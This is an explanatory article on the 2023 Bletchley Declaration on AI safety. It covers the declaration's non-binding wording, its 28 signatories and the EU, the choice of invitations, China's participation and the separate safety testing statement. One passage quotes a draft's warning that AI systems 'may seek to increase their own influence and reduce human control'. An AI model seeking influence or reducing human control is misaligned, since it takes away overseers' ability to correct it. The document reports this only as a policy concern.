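# Signatories of the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety

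## What the Bletchley Declaration says and who endorsed it

The Bletchley Declaration is a statement on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that 28 countries and the European Union endorsed at the AI Safety Summit on 1 November 2023. Britain published it the same day. The British government held the summit on 1 and 2 November to discuss the safety of the most capable AI systems. The venue was Bletchley Park, the English estate where codebreakers worked during the Second World War. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) puts attendance at about 150 people, including ministers, company executives, academics and members of civil society groups.

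It is a political declaration, meaning a statement of shared views and intentions that creates no legal duties.

### The text, from beginning to end

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) is roughly 1,300 words long and begins with the benefits of AI. The governments affirm that AI should be safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and hope for gains in public services, food security, science, clean energy and climate. They then discuss the risks of AI already used in areas such as housing, employment, health and justice, mentioning bias, privacy, fairness and deceptive content. They do not discuss "frontier" AI until the fourth paragraph.

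The Bletchley Declaration defines frontier AI as covering two kinds of system. The first is highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks, including foundation models, which developers can adapt to many uses. The second is narrow AI, built for a particular kind of task, with capabilities that could cause harm. Either kind counts as frontier AI only if it matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. The Declaration sets no threshold of computing power and names no products, so someone still has to compare a system with those models to decide whether it qualifies.

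The Bletchley Declaration says that substantial risks from frontier AI may come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system acts in ways its makers and users did not want. These risks arise partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do, which makes their capabilities hard to predict, according to the declaration. The signatories are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about the chance that frontier AI will amplify disinformation.

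In the strongest wording in the document, the governments then warn of potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most significant capabilities of these models. A reader commenting on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observed that the wording stops short of mentioning an AI takeover or human extinction. After the warning, the governments call it especially urgent to understand the risks and the actions that might address them.

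Because many of the risks are international, the governments want to address them together, through existing bodies and future summits. They assign a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety to the developers of frontier AI, who should test and evaluate their systems. They also encourage these developers and others to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing harmful capabilities.

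The Bletchley Declaration sets out a two-part agenda for frontier AI. First, the signatories will identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them, which they will maintain as capabilities grow. Second, each country will develop its own risk-based policies, working with the others as appropriate. The second part also includes more transparency from companies, metrics for evaluating models, tools for safety testing, and expertise in government.

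To advance the agenda, the governments support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety", but they founded no new institution for it. The network is meant to encompass and complement existing and new collaborations between states. The declaration closes with a promise of continued dialogue and research and the hope of meeting again in 2024. The first concrete joint scientific work came a day later, when the countries present backed a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner.

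### What endorsement committed a government to

The Bletchley Declaration has no operative clauses saying what the parties "shall" do and no rules on ratification or entry into force, all of which a treaty normally has. The word "shall" does not appear in it. "Must" appears once, in a statement that safety must be considered across the life cycle of AI, which does not say that governments must do so. The Declaration sets no deadline, budget or reporting duty, and it creates no body to check compliance.

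The verbs that do the work are softer. The governments "affirm" five times, always to state a belief or a need. They "welcome", "note" and "recognise" the efforts and concerns of others. They "encourage" once, and the addressees are "all relevant actors", chiefly companies, who endorsed nothing by being encouraged. The firmest verb is "resolve", which occurs four times. What the governments resolve to do is:

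- work together for safe and responsible AI;
- intensify, sustain and broaden their cooperation on frontier risks;
- support the research network;
- keep up a global dialogue and continue research.

All four are promises to cooperate or to study. None requires a state to pass a law, test a model or restrain a company.

Even these promises are qualified. Five passages contain "where appropriate" or "as appropriate", including the governments' undertaking to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. The phrase "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" appears twice, first to let countries classify risks in their own way and then, in the agenda, to acknowledge that their policies may differ. On regulation, the governments say only that countries should "consider the importance" of an approach that favours innovation and is proportionate to the risks.

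This latitude helps explain how governments with very different rules could agree on one text. At the summit, participants described the EU's AI Act, the American executive order on AI, China's governance framework and Britain's planned response to its white paper on regulation. According to the UK Government's chair's summary, many affirmed that countries' approaches could be compatible without their domestic rules being completely uniform. Several also suggested that existing voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing, an idea the participants left for later meetings.

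The governments described their commitments in modest terms. Britain's technology department told the UK Parliament in a written statement, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), that the declaration committed countries to collaborate further on a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks. In the Australian Government's *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*, the country's industry and science minister presented it as a signal of commitment to work with other countries on "the right guardrails". A government that endorsed the text and then did nothing would have broken no law and would face, at most, reproach from other governments.

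On 2 November, a smaller group of countries and companies backed state-led testing of new models before release in a statement separate from the declaration. The two documents are easily confused in news of the summit.

### The governments on the list

The published list is alphabetical. Arranged by region, it looks like this:

| Region | Number | Endorsing governments, 1 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
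| Africa | 3 | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Americas | 4 | Brazil, Canada, Chile, United States |
| Asia and the Pacific | 8 | Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea |
| Europe, EU members | 6 | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain |
| Europe, outside the EU | 3 | Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
| Middle East and Türkiye | 4 | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
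| **All countries** | **28** | |
| International organisation | 1 | European Union |

New Zealand, which joined on 23 October 2024, is not in the table.

Europe and the Asia-Pacific region account for 17 of the 28 countries, while Africa has three and Latin America two. The list is still broader than the groups in which governments had mostly discussed AI until then. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, Michael Frank noted that the countries came from every region and income group. He compared the guest list with the G7 group of large advanced economies, the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and the Global Partnership on AI. Nine of the countries at Bletchley Park belonged to none of these forums: China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and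 the United Arab Emirates.

### Why the count varies between 27, 28 and 29

The list has 29 entries, and the differences come from how people treat two of them: the EU, and the country doing the counting.

Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the declaration, but some sources give the number of countries as 27 or 29. The Reuters report *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (James and Suleiman, 2023) gave the total as "28 countries and the European Union". SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023) also counted 28, made up of the United States, Britain, China and 25 others, without the EU. The Science Media Centre's *AI Safety Summit in the UK* (2023), a collection of expert comment from New Zealand, counted the EU as a country to reach 29. The Australian Government wrote that Australia had signed "alongside the EU and 27 countries",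 a figure that excludes Australia itself.

The UK Government's press release *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) added to the confusion by counting the EU in two ways. It first gave the total as 28 countries "including the US, EU and China", which puts the EU inside the 28, and a few lines later as 28 countries "as well as the EU", which matches the list. Sunak, the prime minister, avoided the problem in the same release by saying "more than 25 countries".

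A signatory of the Bletchley Declaration is a government that the text names as having agreed to it, whether or not anyone physically signed it. The Australian government and Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, both used the word "signed" loosely, since the published text has no signature page. The names are listed under the words "The countries represented were", which on their own could describe a record of attendance. But the original document of the AI Safety Summit (2023), dated 1 November, has the heading "Agreement" directly above that line, though the current web version omits it. Britain, as chair, also recorded that the countries attending had agreed to the declaration.

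The EU fits this description because a note at the end of the declaration says that "governments" and "countries" include international organisations acting within their legislative or executive competences, meaning their powers to make or carry out law. The EU has such powers, so it could endorse the text in its own name. The note gives some support to the count of 29, although "28 countries and the EU" is clearer. It does not extend endorsement to the 21 EU members missing from the list, such as Poland and Sweden.

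### Whether the list holds most of the world's people and output

Britain's technology department told Parliament that the 28 governments represented "a majority of the world's population and economy". It gave no supporting calculation, but the claim is easy to check.

The World Bank's *Gross domestic product 2023* gives each country's output in US dollars. The country population figures below are United Nations estimates for mid-2023, and the world population total comes from the World Bank's *Population, Total for World*. The list includes the EU and, under their own names, six of its members, so the sums count those six once and add the other 21 separately. The sums exclude Hong Kong and Macao, which both sets of country figures show separately from China.

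| | Population, 2023 (billions) | GDP, 2023 (US$ trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 listed countries outside the EU | 4.63 | 71.39 |
| Six listed EU members | 0.28 | 12.99 |
| **The 28 countries** | **4.91** | **84.38** |
| Other 21 EU members | 0.17 | 5.36 |
| **The 28 countries and the rest of the EU** | **5.08** | **89.74** |
| World | 8.06 | 105.44 |
| Share of world, 28 countries | 61% | 80% |
| Share of world, with the rest of the EU | 63% | 85% |

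The claim holds on both measures and under either treatment of the EU. Mixing two sources for population makes no real difference, since the World Bank's *Population 2022* (2023), which has both country and world figures, also gives 61 and 63 per cent. Double counting would matter far more, since adding the output of the whole EU to that of the 28 countries would give 97 per cent of the world economy.

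The signatories make up a majority of the world's population only if both China and India, with about 1.4 billion people each, are counted. Leaving out either one lowers the share to roughly 45 per cent, even with every EU member included. The signatories would still account for most of the world economy if either the United States or China were left out, but not if both were.

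## How the list of countries was drawn up, and who was absent

The British government took about five months to choose the countries that came to the summit at Bletchley Park. Only countries at the summit endorsed the declaration in November 2023, so the guest list largely determined the signatories. The government described in general terms the guests it wanted, but did not explain why it picked one country over another.

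### From "likeminded allies" to 28 nations

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, during a visit to Washington to meet President Joe Biden. The UK Government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, promised a meeting of "key countries", companies and researchers, but did not name the countries. It also said Sunak would stress the importance of "likeminded allies" in building an international framework for AI, and that the G7 leaders had all backed a shared approach in May. A reader could easily have expected a summit of Western democracies and their close partners.

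Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a copy of the official record, includes an exchange on 29 June between two Conservative MPs, Greg Clark and David Davis. Clark had spoken of action "at least among like-minded countries", and Davis objected that the exercise would be futile without China. Clark replied that the initiative should be global, with like-minded nations working together on security. The summit eventually took much the same form.

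On 4 July Clark asked Sunak whether the summit was for like-minded countries, such as the US and Japan, or for all countries. Clark was speaking at the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of Commons committees question the prime minister. He mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear watchdog, whose members include China and Russia, as a model for the second option. Sunak said it was "quite early thinking" and that talking the problem through with like-minded countries seemed "a sensible step" (House of Commons Liaison Committee, *Evidence from the Prime Minister*, 2023).

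Press coverage made this answer sound firmer than it was. The Independent's *World ‘a long way’ from alliance on AI, Sunak says* reported Sunak as saying that an AI alliance including nations such as China and Russia was a long way off. In the transcript, Sunak said that an AI equivalent of the IAEA was a long way off. Clark, not Sunak, named China and Russia.

In August Sunak appointed Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and Jonathan Black, a former senior diplomat, as representatives to prepare the summit (*Britain appoints tech expert, diplomat to spearhead its AI summit*, a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, 2023). Later that month the UK Government said the two men would "rally leading AI nations" over the next three months. They began formal discussions with countries at the start of September.

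UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), citing a report by the news site Sifted, says that by 7 September Britain had invited only six of the 27 EU member states: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. These were also the only EU member states that later endorsed the declaration.

By the time of the summit, the organisers used "like-minded" only for a smaller session on the second day. A week after the summit, Clifford told MPs that the organisers had decided "early on" to make the first day "broad and inclusive" (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023).

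In mid-October, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that about 100 people from 28 nations were expected to attend. Britain had already sent attendees a draft declaration dated 16 October, and officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October.

Invited governments could therefore comment on the text, which did change. The draft used "must" in calling for AI to be safe and human-centric, where the final version uses "should". The published declaration also omits the draft's warning that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". Nobody has said publicly which governments asked for these changes, and Clifford declined to tell MPs about the negotiations.

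### What the government published about its choices

The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a set of guidance pages first published on 25 September, comes closest to stating a selection criterion. Its introduction says the summit would bring together "a small number of countries", along with academics, companies and civil society representatives, "who have already done thinking in this area". The guidance does not define that thinking or say how officials would judge it.

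The criterion cannot explain the list if it covers work on AI in general. Mexico and Slovenia had some record of international work on AI as founding members of the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, yet neither was at Bletchley Park. If the organisers meant only work on frontier AI, few governments had done much of it by 2023.

The size of the event was a more definite constraint, since the guidance limited it to around 100 participants. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* quoted Clifford as saying that this meant "very tough decisions about invitations". He planned to divide the places roughly between cabinet ministers, company heads, academics and civil society. An even split would have allowed one minister from each of about 25 governments. About 150 people came, but the number of countries stayed at the 28 expected in October.

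National security also played a part. When an MP asked whether the Chinese genomics company BGI Group, or firms connected with it, had received invitations, the technology department did not say. It replied, in a written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that Britain had considered national security in its decisions so that "partnerships and invitees" would match its interests. The answer does not show whether this kept any country out.

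The government did not publish the list of confirmed attendees until 31 October, the day before the summit opened. Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government's AI Summit* (2023) reported on 23 October that the department had refused several requests for the guest list. Officials said "We do not confirm attendees this far in advance" and called this normal for such summits.

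The government did not release the invitation list, even after the summit. In November 2023 an MP asked for both the invitation and attendance lists, but Saqib Bhatti, answering for the department, referred only to a published list of organisations that had attended (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Summit*, 2023). In January 2024 he described the published names more carefully, as those who had confirmed their attendance beforehand, and promised a more detailed list of attendees "in due course" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Summit*, 2024).

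### The confirmed attendees list and the declaration compared

The difference between confirming and attending matters because the two published lists do not match. The confirmed attendees page of the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance lists 27 governments, which makes 28 countries with Britain as host. The declaration also lists 28 countries, but each group of 28 includes one country that the other does not.

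| Name | Confirmed attendees list, 31 October 2023 | Declaration, 1 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 26 foreign governments | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Host, so not on the list | Yes |
| New Zealand | Yes | No |
| Chile | No | Yes |
| European Union | Yes, as the European Commission | Yes |

The European Commission is one of seven multilateral organisations on the list of confirmed attendees. The other six are the United Nations, UNESCO, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the International Telecommunication Union and the Global Partnership on AI, none of which endorsed the declaration.

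No published document connects Chile's inclusion with New Zealand's absence, so it is unclear whether Chile took New Zealand's place. The October press reports do not list all 28 nations then expected, so Chile may already have been among them.

### New Zealand and Chile

New Zealand had held an election on 14 October 2023 and was still waiting for a new government to form when RNZ's *New Zealand representatives to join world-first global AI summit* (2023) reported on 29 October that officials expected to attend and had already joined briefings. The business ministry was discussing with Britain what level of representation would be appropriate under a caretaker government. Two days later, New Zealand was on the list of confirmed attendees.

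New Zealand had no representative at the summit. RNZ's *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023) reported on 3 November that this was why the country had not signed the declaration, but did not explain its absence. *Responsible AI toolkits launched as nations release the Bletchley Declaration on AI*, from ITP, a New Zealand body for technology professionals, called the reason for the absence unclear and suggested that the pending change of government might have contributed.

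This is plausible, given what the ministry had said a few days earlier, but no official statement confirms it. It also would not explain the whole delay, because the new government took office on 27 November 2023 and did not join the declaration until 23 October 2024, almost eleven months later. By then it had signed a ministerial statement at the next AI summit, in Seoul in May.

New Zealand's technology minister, Judith Collins, announced the decision. In *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, she called the declaration "an important international agreement" and presented it as consistent with the cabinet's approach to AI, which follows the OECD's principles. She did not discuss New Zealand's absence in 2023. The UK Government added New Zealand to its web page on 13 February 2025, in a separate line below the original countries. Earlier copies of the declaration do not mention the country.

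Chile's case is the reverse, and even less well documented. It was missing from the list of confirmed attendees but appeared in the declaration from the start. LUMSA, a university in Rome, posted a copy on 2 November 2023 that already includes it. Clifford told MPs that all 28 attending countries had signed, and in a later submission to the United Nations, Chile listed the British summit among those it had taken part in. There is no published explanation for the discrepancy, but Chile may have confirmed late, or officials may have left it off the earlier list by mistake.

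### Which countries were absent

Four of the 19 countries in the G20, the group of major economies, are missing from the declaration: Argentina, Mexico, Russia and South Africa. Twenty-one of the EU's 27 members are also missing, although the EU endorsed the text as an organisation. Of Africa's 54 countries, only Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are on the list.

Of the 193 members of the United Nations, 165 did not endorse the declaration in 2023. A country's absence does not show that Britain refused it a place, or that it refused to come. The available information about these countries varies widely.

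| Public evidence | Countries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Not invited by 7 September, according to the press | EU members other than the six that came | 21 |
| Expected, but absent | New Zealand, South Africa | 2 |
| No public record of whether Britain invited them | Argentina, Mexico, Russia, 50 African countries and 89 others | 142 |

The evidence for the 21 EU members is Sifted's report, which does not rule out later invitations. The evidence for New Zealand is an official list. South Africa is in the table only because one line in UKTN's preview of the summit named it among the countries expected. It was not on the list of confirmed attendees about a week later, and it may never have accepted or even received an invitation.

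Russia was absent. Britain was then arming Ukraine against the Russian invasion, and Ukraine was at the summit, so an invitation to Moscow would have been surprising. However, the British government did not publicly say that it had decided against inviting Russia.

The confirmed attendees list included institutions from some absent countries, such as the National University of Córdoba in Argentina. Their presence did not make their governments signatories.

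A country could take part without its leader, because a minister or official could represent it. President Joe Biden did not attend, but his vice-president, Kamala Harris, did, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) noted. President Emmanuel Macron of France was also absent, though UKTN had thought he was likely to attend. The United States and France both endorsed the declaration. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended in person, but the UN is not a signatory.

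### Whether the group was too narrow

Much of the criticism before the summit was about companies and campaigners rather than countries. Ryan Carrier, who runs the AI standards group ForHumanity, told Tech Monitor that the event could become a "closed door, undemocratic meeting with industry". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation* complained that the organisers had invited only a small subset of the civil society groups working on AI.

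Sebastián Lehuedé, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, criticised the choice of countries. Writing for a London School of Economics blog in the week of the summit, he argued that Britain was presenting a meeting of a few countries as a global forum. He contrasted the summit with China's new Global AI Governance Initiative, which encouraged developing countries to take part, and with an agreement among 20 Latin American and Caribbean countries to seek a common voice on AI.

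Lehuedé also objected to the agenda, which he expected to cover only misuse and loss of control. His examples of neglected harms included one from Chile, where residents of a drought-stricken area were fighting a water-intensive data centre, and one from Kenya, where workers labelled AI training data for less than two dollars an hour. Both countries' governments endorsed the declaration that week, so including them in the summit did not by itself address his complaint. The agenda was broader than he expected, however, as Clifford told MPs that the sessions had also dealt with bias, misinformation and election interference.

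After the summit, a comment published by the University of Cambridge welcomed China's presence but said that "most of the world was absent". It warned against letting a "club of wealthy countries" develop AI while the rest of the world merely lives with the results. The list did include some poorer countries, however, and Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, thought it remarkable that the summit had included governments such as those of Kenya, Indonesia and Rwanda. They saw a weakness in the small number of researchers and other non-government participants from poorer countries. These participants had learned a month or less beforehand that they would be attending, while British visas took three weeks on average.

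The UK government had called the group "globally representative" in a summary of its work before the summit, but its main defence was that the meeting had to be small to achieve its objectives. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, admitted to UKTN that limited space was a "downside of Bletchley Park", but said it had brought "real focus and discipline" to the guest list and the agenda. Clifford stressed speed, telling MPs that UN processes traditionally take a long time. Ciaran Martin, a professor at Oxford, defended the result in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* because he thought the alternative was "nothing at all" rather than a better event.

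A small group probably made the text easier to finish. Only 16 days passed between the date of the draft and publication, and Clifford said that even with 28 countries the declaration had to stay "relatively high-level". But the need for a small meeting does not explain why almost no countries were added afterwards. New Zealand joined a year later without any change to the text, and other governments could have done the same. The signatories had resolved to broaden their cooperation "with further countries", yet Britain's page lists no other later additions.

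## China's invitation, its endorsement and the second day

China was the most disputed guest at the AI Safety Summit. The British government spent the summer of 2023 deciding whether to invite it, and Conservative politicians were still arguing about the decision a week before the summit opened.

### From the calls in June to the invitation in September

Early talk of like-minded countries suggested that Sunak would leave China out. Two senior Conservative MPs objected almost at once, Devlin (2023) reported on 8 June in *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak*. Tobias Ellwood, who chaired the Commons defence committee, said Britain "absolutely" should invite China. He compared AI to nuclear power and wanted strict international rules with "total buy-in from the start". Alicia Kearns, who chaired the foreign affairs committee, wanted to understand China's AI capabilities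 better and to seek global standards.

In August, officials were still debating whether to invite China. The Asia Business Daily's *Will the AI Summit in the UK this Fall Take Place?* reported on 17 August that allies would probably oppose sharing AI-related information with China, but that Britain wanted a multilateral summit and would find it hard to exclude such a large AI power.

Later that month Politico reported resistance from Japan, the United States and the EU. According to *China's anticipated presence at UK AI summit defies opposition*, an online rewrite of Politico's story, Japan thought democracies should agree on how to govern AI before they invited China. American and EU officials had reservations but left the decision to the UK. Unnamed industry figures who knew of the British government's thinking described a possible compromise in which China would join the policy discussions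 but not the showpiece diplomatic events. Their description closely matches what happened in November.

At the end of August, James Cleverly became the first British foreign secretary to visit China in five years. He met Vice President Han Zheng and Foreign Minister Wang Yi in Beijing. The UK government's *Foreign Secretary's meetings with China's Foreign Minister and Vice President, August 2023* (2023), published on 30 August, says they agreed on AI's potential and on the need for global coordination to reduce its risks. Cleverly also raised Hong Kong, Xinjiang and China's sanctions on British MPs. The account does not mention the summit.

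Less than two weeks later, the Sunday Times revealed that police had arrested two men in March under the Official Secrets Act, one of them a researcher in the British parliament accused of spying for China. The researcher said he was innocent. Sunak raised "very strong concerns" about interference in British democracy when he met Li Qiang, China's premier, at the G20 summit in September. China dismissed the spying claim as a "political farce", according to Hong Kong Free Press's *China slams UK spying reports as political farce and malicious slander* (2023).

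Cleverly nevertheless confirmed the invitation on 19 September. He argued that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI while excluding "one of the leading nations in AI tech". Hughes (2023) reported in *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row* that journalists asked Downing Street whether China now counted as like-minded. Sunak's spokesman did not say yes, but called China an authoritarian country that posed "a significant challenge". He said Britain should engage with it only when this served the British public. A few days later Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told the Financial Times that Britain was still "working through" how China would take part.

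### China's initiative and Truss's letter

President Xi Jinping announced China's own programme for governing AI, the Global AI Governance Initiative, on 18 October at the Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing meeting for countries in China's international infrastructure programme. China's ambassador to the UN sent the text to the secretary-general five days later (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

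Much of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, would have fitted easily into a Western declaration. It calls for a "people-centered approach", a testing system based on levels of risk, protection of privacy, and AI that "always remains under human control". It also supports UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI.

The initiative also says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their "size, strength, or social system", and calls for open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) took this as a reference to the United States, which had tightened its controls on exports of AI chips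 the day before Xi spoke.

On the morning of 26 October, LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023) reported that China had said yes. Sunak then addressed critics of the invitation in a speech at the Royal Society in London. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) argued that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. He conceded that inviting China might not have been the easy choice, but said it was right.

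Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, published a letter to him later that day asking him to withdraw the invitation. City AM's *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules* says the letter emerged after Sunak's speech, although press reports set his words beside hers as if he were replying. Truss wrote that the Chinese state had used technology to oppress millions of people and saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". She thought Dowden's 2020 decision to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G networks should have guided the invitations. She added that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit, given its "cavalier attitude to international law".

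Conservatives wary of China did not all agree with Truss. Forrest and Devlin (2023), in *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China*, quoted the former party leader Iain Duncan Smith, who said the government's stance "smells of appeasement" and that engagement made Britain look weak. But Bob Seely, an MP who had pushed for a tougher policy on Beijing, called the invitation "broadly good news". He accepted the risk that China would learn what others were doing and then go its own way, but did not want to exclude it before talks had begun.

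Sunak admitted he could not be completely certain China would come. Two days before the summit, Chatham House thought Beijing was keeping open the option of withdrawing because of the new American chip controls.

### Why China's endorsement drew attention

China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology. He shared the stage at the opening session on 1 November with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department had announced new chip controls two weeks earlier.

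The controls restricted the sale and resale to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023) notes that they covered the H800 and A800 chips from Nvidia, an American company whose products many Chinese developers used for generative AI. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of violating the principles of competition and a market economy. The two governments still endorsed the same text on AI risks on the summit's opening day.

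China's endorsement also mattered because of its standing in AI. Jeffrey Ding, a professor at George Washington University, described China and the United States as the two major players in developing some frontier models (Henshall, 2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*). China was still behind at the time. Ding said that ChatGPT sometimes outperformed Ernie Bot, the chatbot from China's Baidu, even when users wrote in Chinese. China belonged to neither the G7 nor the OECD, so Western governments had been developing their main shared principles on AI without it.

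A 2023 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, called the summit's progress "a major diplomatic achievement" and counted the signatures of China, Brazil, India and Indonesia as part of it.

Bill Drexel, a researcher at another Washington institute, the Center for a New American Security, was less impressed. He told Henshall that people who thought the summit had brought the two powers together on AI would "miss the forest for the trees". He considered the chip controls close to economic war.

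### What Wu said, and how Britain won China's agreement

Wu told the opening session that China was willing to talk to all sides about AI safety and to help build an international framework for governing AI. He called for a testing and assessment system based on risk levels and said AI must always remain under human control, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). Coulter, Sandle and James of Reuters quoted him as saying that countries "have equal rights to develop and use AI", regardless of their size. He also wanted AI technologies to be open source. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reported that China's delegation asked for developing countries to be better represented in global governance.

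Almost all of this came from the Global AI Governance Initiative, some of it nearly word for word. Wu was presenting a position Beijing had published two weeks earlier, so his speech is poor evidence that the summit changed China's views. The reports from Reuters and NBC DFW do not quote him repeating the initiative's attacks on exclusive groups and coercive measures, but Drexel took his remark that all nations have the right to develop AI as an allusion to the chip controls.

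Little is public about how British officials won Beijing's agreement. After Cleverly's talks, Sunak's representatives for the summit, Clifford and Black, worked out with Chinese officials how China would take part. Britain let China choose its own delegate and gave Wu a prominent place at the opening. Donelan, the technology secretary, publicly praised China's attendance as a "massive" gesture. Separate sessions on the second day also let Britain's allies meet without China present.

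The declaration's wording probably helped too. It allows for national circumstances and welcomes policies that help developing countries build AI capacity, which was also one of the initiative's aims. It does not mention open-source release or export controls, so neither China nor the United States had to make concessions on them. But no published account shows which of these passages, if any, Chinese negotiators asked for.

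### Two accounts of 2 November

The British and Chinese governments gave different impressions of the second day. Forrest and Devlin reported beforehand that Britain would not invite Chinese officials to it. On 1 November Dowden told Bloomberg TV that like-minded countries would work together in some sessions, "so it might not be appropriate for China to join".

The next day Sunak chaired what Britain called "a small group of like-minded senior representatives from governments around the world". The group included Harris, the US vice-president, and the president of the European Commission. Britain did not list China among the participants, and Wu did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph. When a journalist asked why China had been excluded, Sunak did not answer directly but said he had achieved the outcome he wanted.

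On 3 November China's science ministry said that Wu had in fact attended the ministerial meeting on the second day, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). When Reuters asked why he had not appeared at the public events, the ministry referred it to the British department responsible for the summit. A British spokesperson declined to comment on individual countries. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2023) had also described the delegation as attending on both days.

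Both accounts could be true. Forrest and Devlin had described two sets of meetings planned for the second day, one between Sunak and a small group and another for ministers, led by Donelan. Wu could have attended Donelan's meeting without joining Sunak's. However, Reuters treated the Chinese statement as a claim about the meeting Sunak chaired, and neither government said publicly which meeting Wu had attended.

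Reuters suggested several reasons why Britain might have kept quiet about Wu. He was junior to the other participants, Britain may have wanted to present a united front, and China did not back the testing agreement reached that day.

### The safety testing statement

That agreement was the safety testing statement. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the governments behind it as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The countries are all of the G7 plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea. Leaders did not have to attend in person. Singapore's prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, was to take part by video, according to the Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong's Participation in the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

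The ten companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. None is Chinese.

Britain issued another text on 2 November, on the scientific report led by Bengio. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) says that the countries represented at Bletchley Park agreed to support it, which includes China. Altogether, the summit's three texts had the following backing:

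| Text | Date | Governments behind it | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November | 28 countries and the EU | Endorsed |
| Support for the "State of the Science" report | 2 November | The countries represented at the summit | Included, though not named |
| Safety testing statement | 2 November | Ten countries and the EU | Not included |

China was therefore not part of a plan for governments to test frontier models before and after release, especially for dangers to national security and public safety. The participating governments also planned to invest in their own testing capacity, exchange staff and work towards shared standards. If they could do so securely, they would share test results with countries where a model was due for release.

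The statement was not binding either, so China missed a place in a working group but did not avoid any legal duties. Sunak said in his closing speech that governments and companies "will work together" on testing new models before release, but the statement mostly sets out what governments "plan" to do, "depending on their circumstances".

China's absence also does not show that it opposed testing, which Wu had called for the day before. The science ministry would not tell Reuters why China had not agreed to the proposal, and it is unclear whether Britain ever asked China to agree. Under the text, governments would cooperate on tests with others that have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". China had the capabilities, but the United States would probably not have shared national security findings with a country whose access to chips it was restricting.

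Journalists asked about China's absence from the testing statement, but most of the declaration's signatories were also absent. The seventeen other absent countries included Brazil, India, Israel and Switzerland.

### Whether the arguments fit the text

Truss's prediction that China would not keep to an agreement is hard to test against the Bletchley Declaration, which is non-binding. China could have continued every policy she objected to without violating a specific duty. Sihao Huang, a researcher at Oxford, told Henshall that China's use of computer vision for surveillance was "somewhat counter to the values" it accepted in international agreements. The declaration refers to protecting human rights but sets no rule on surveillance.

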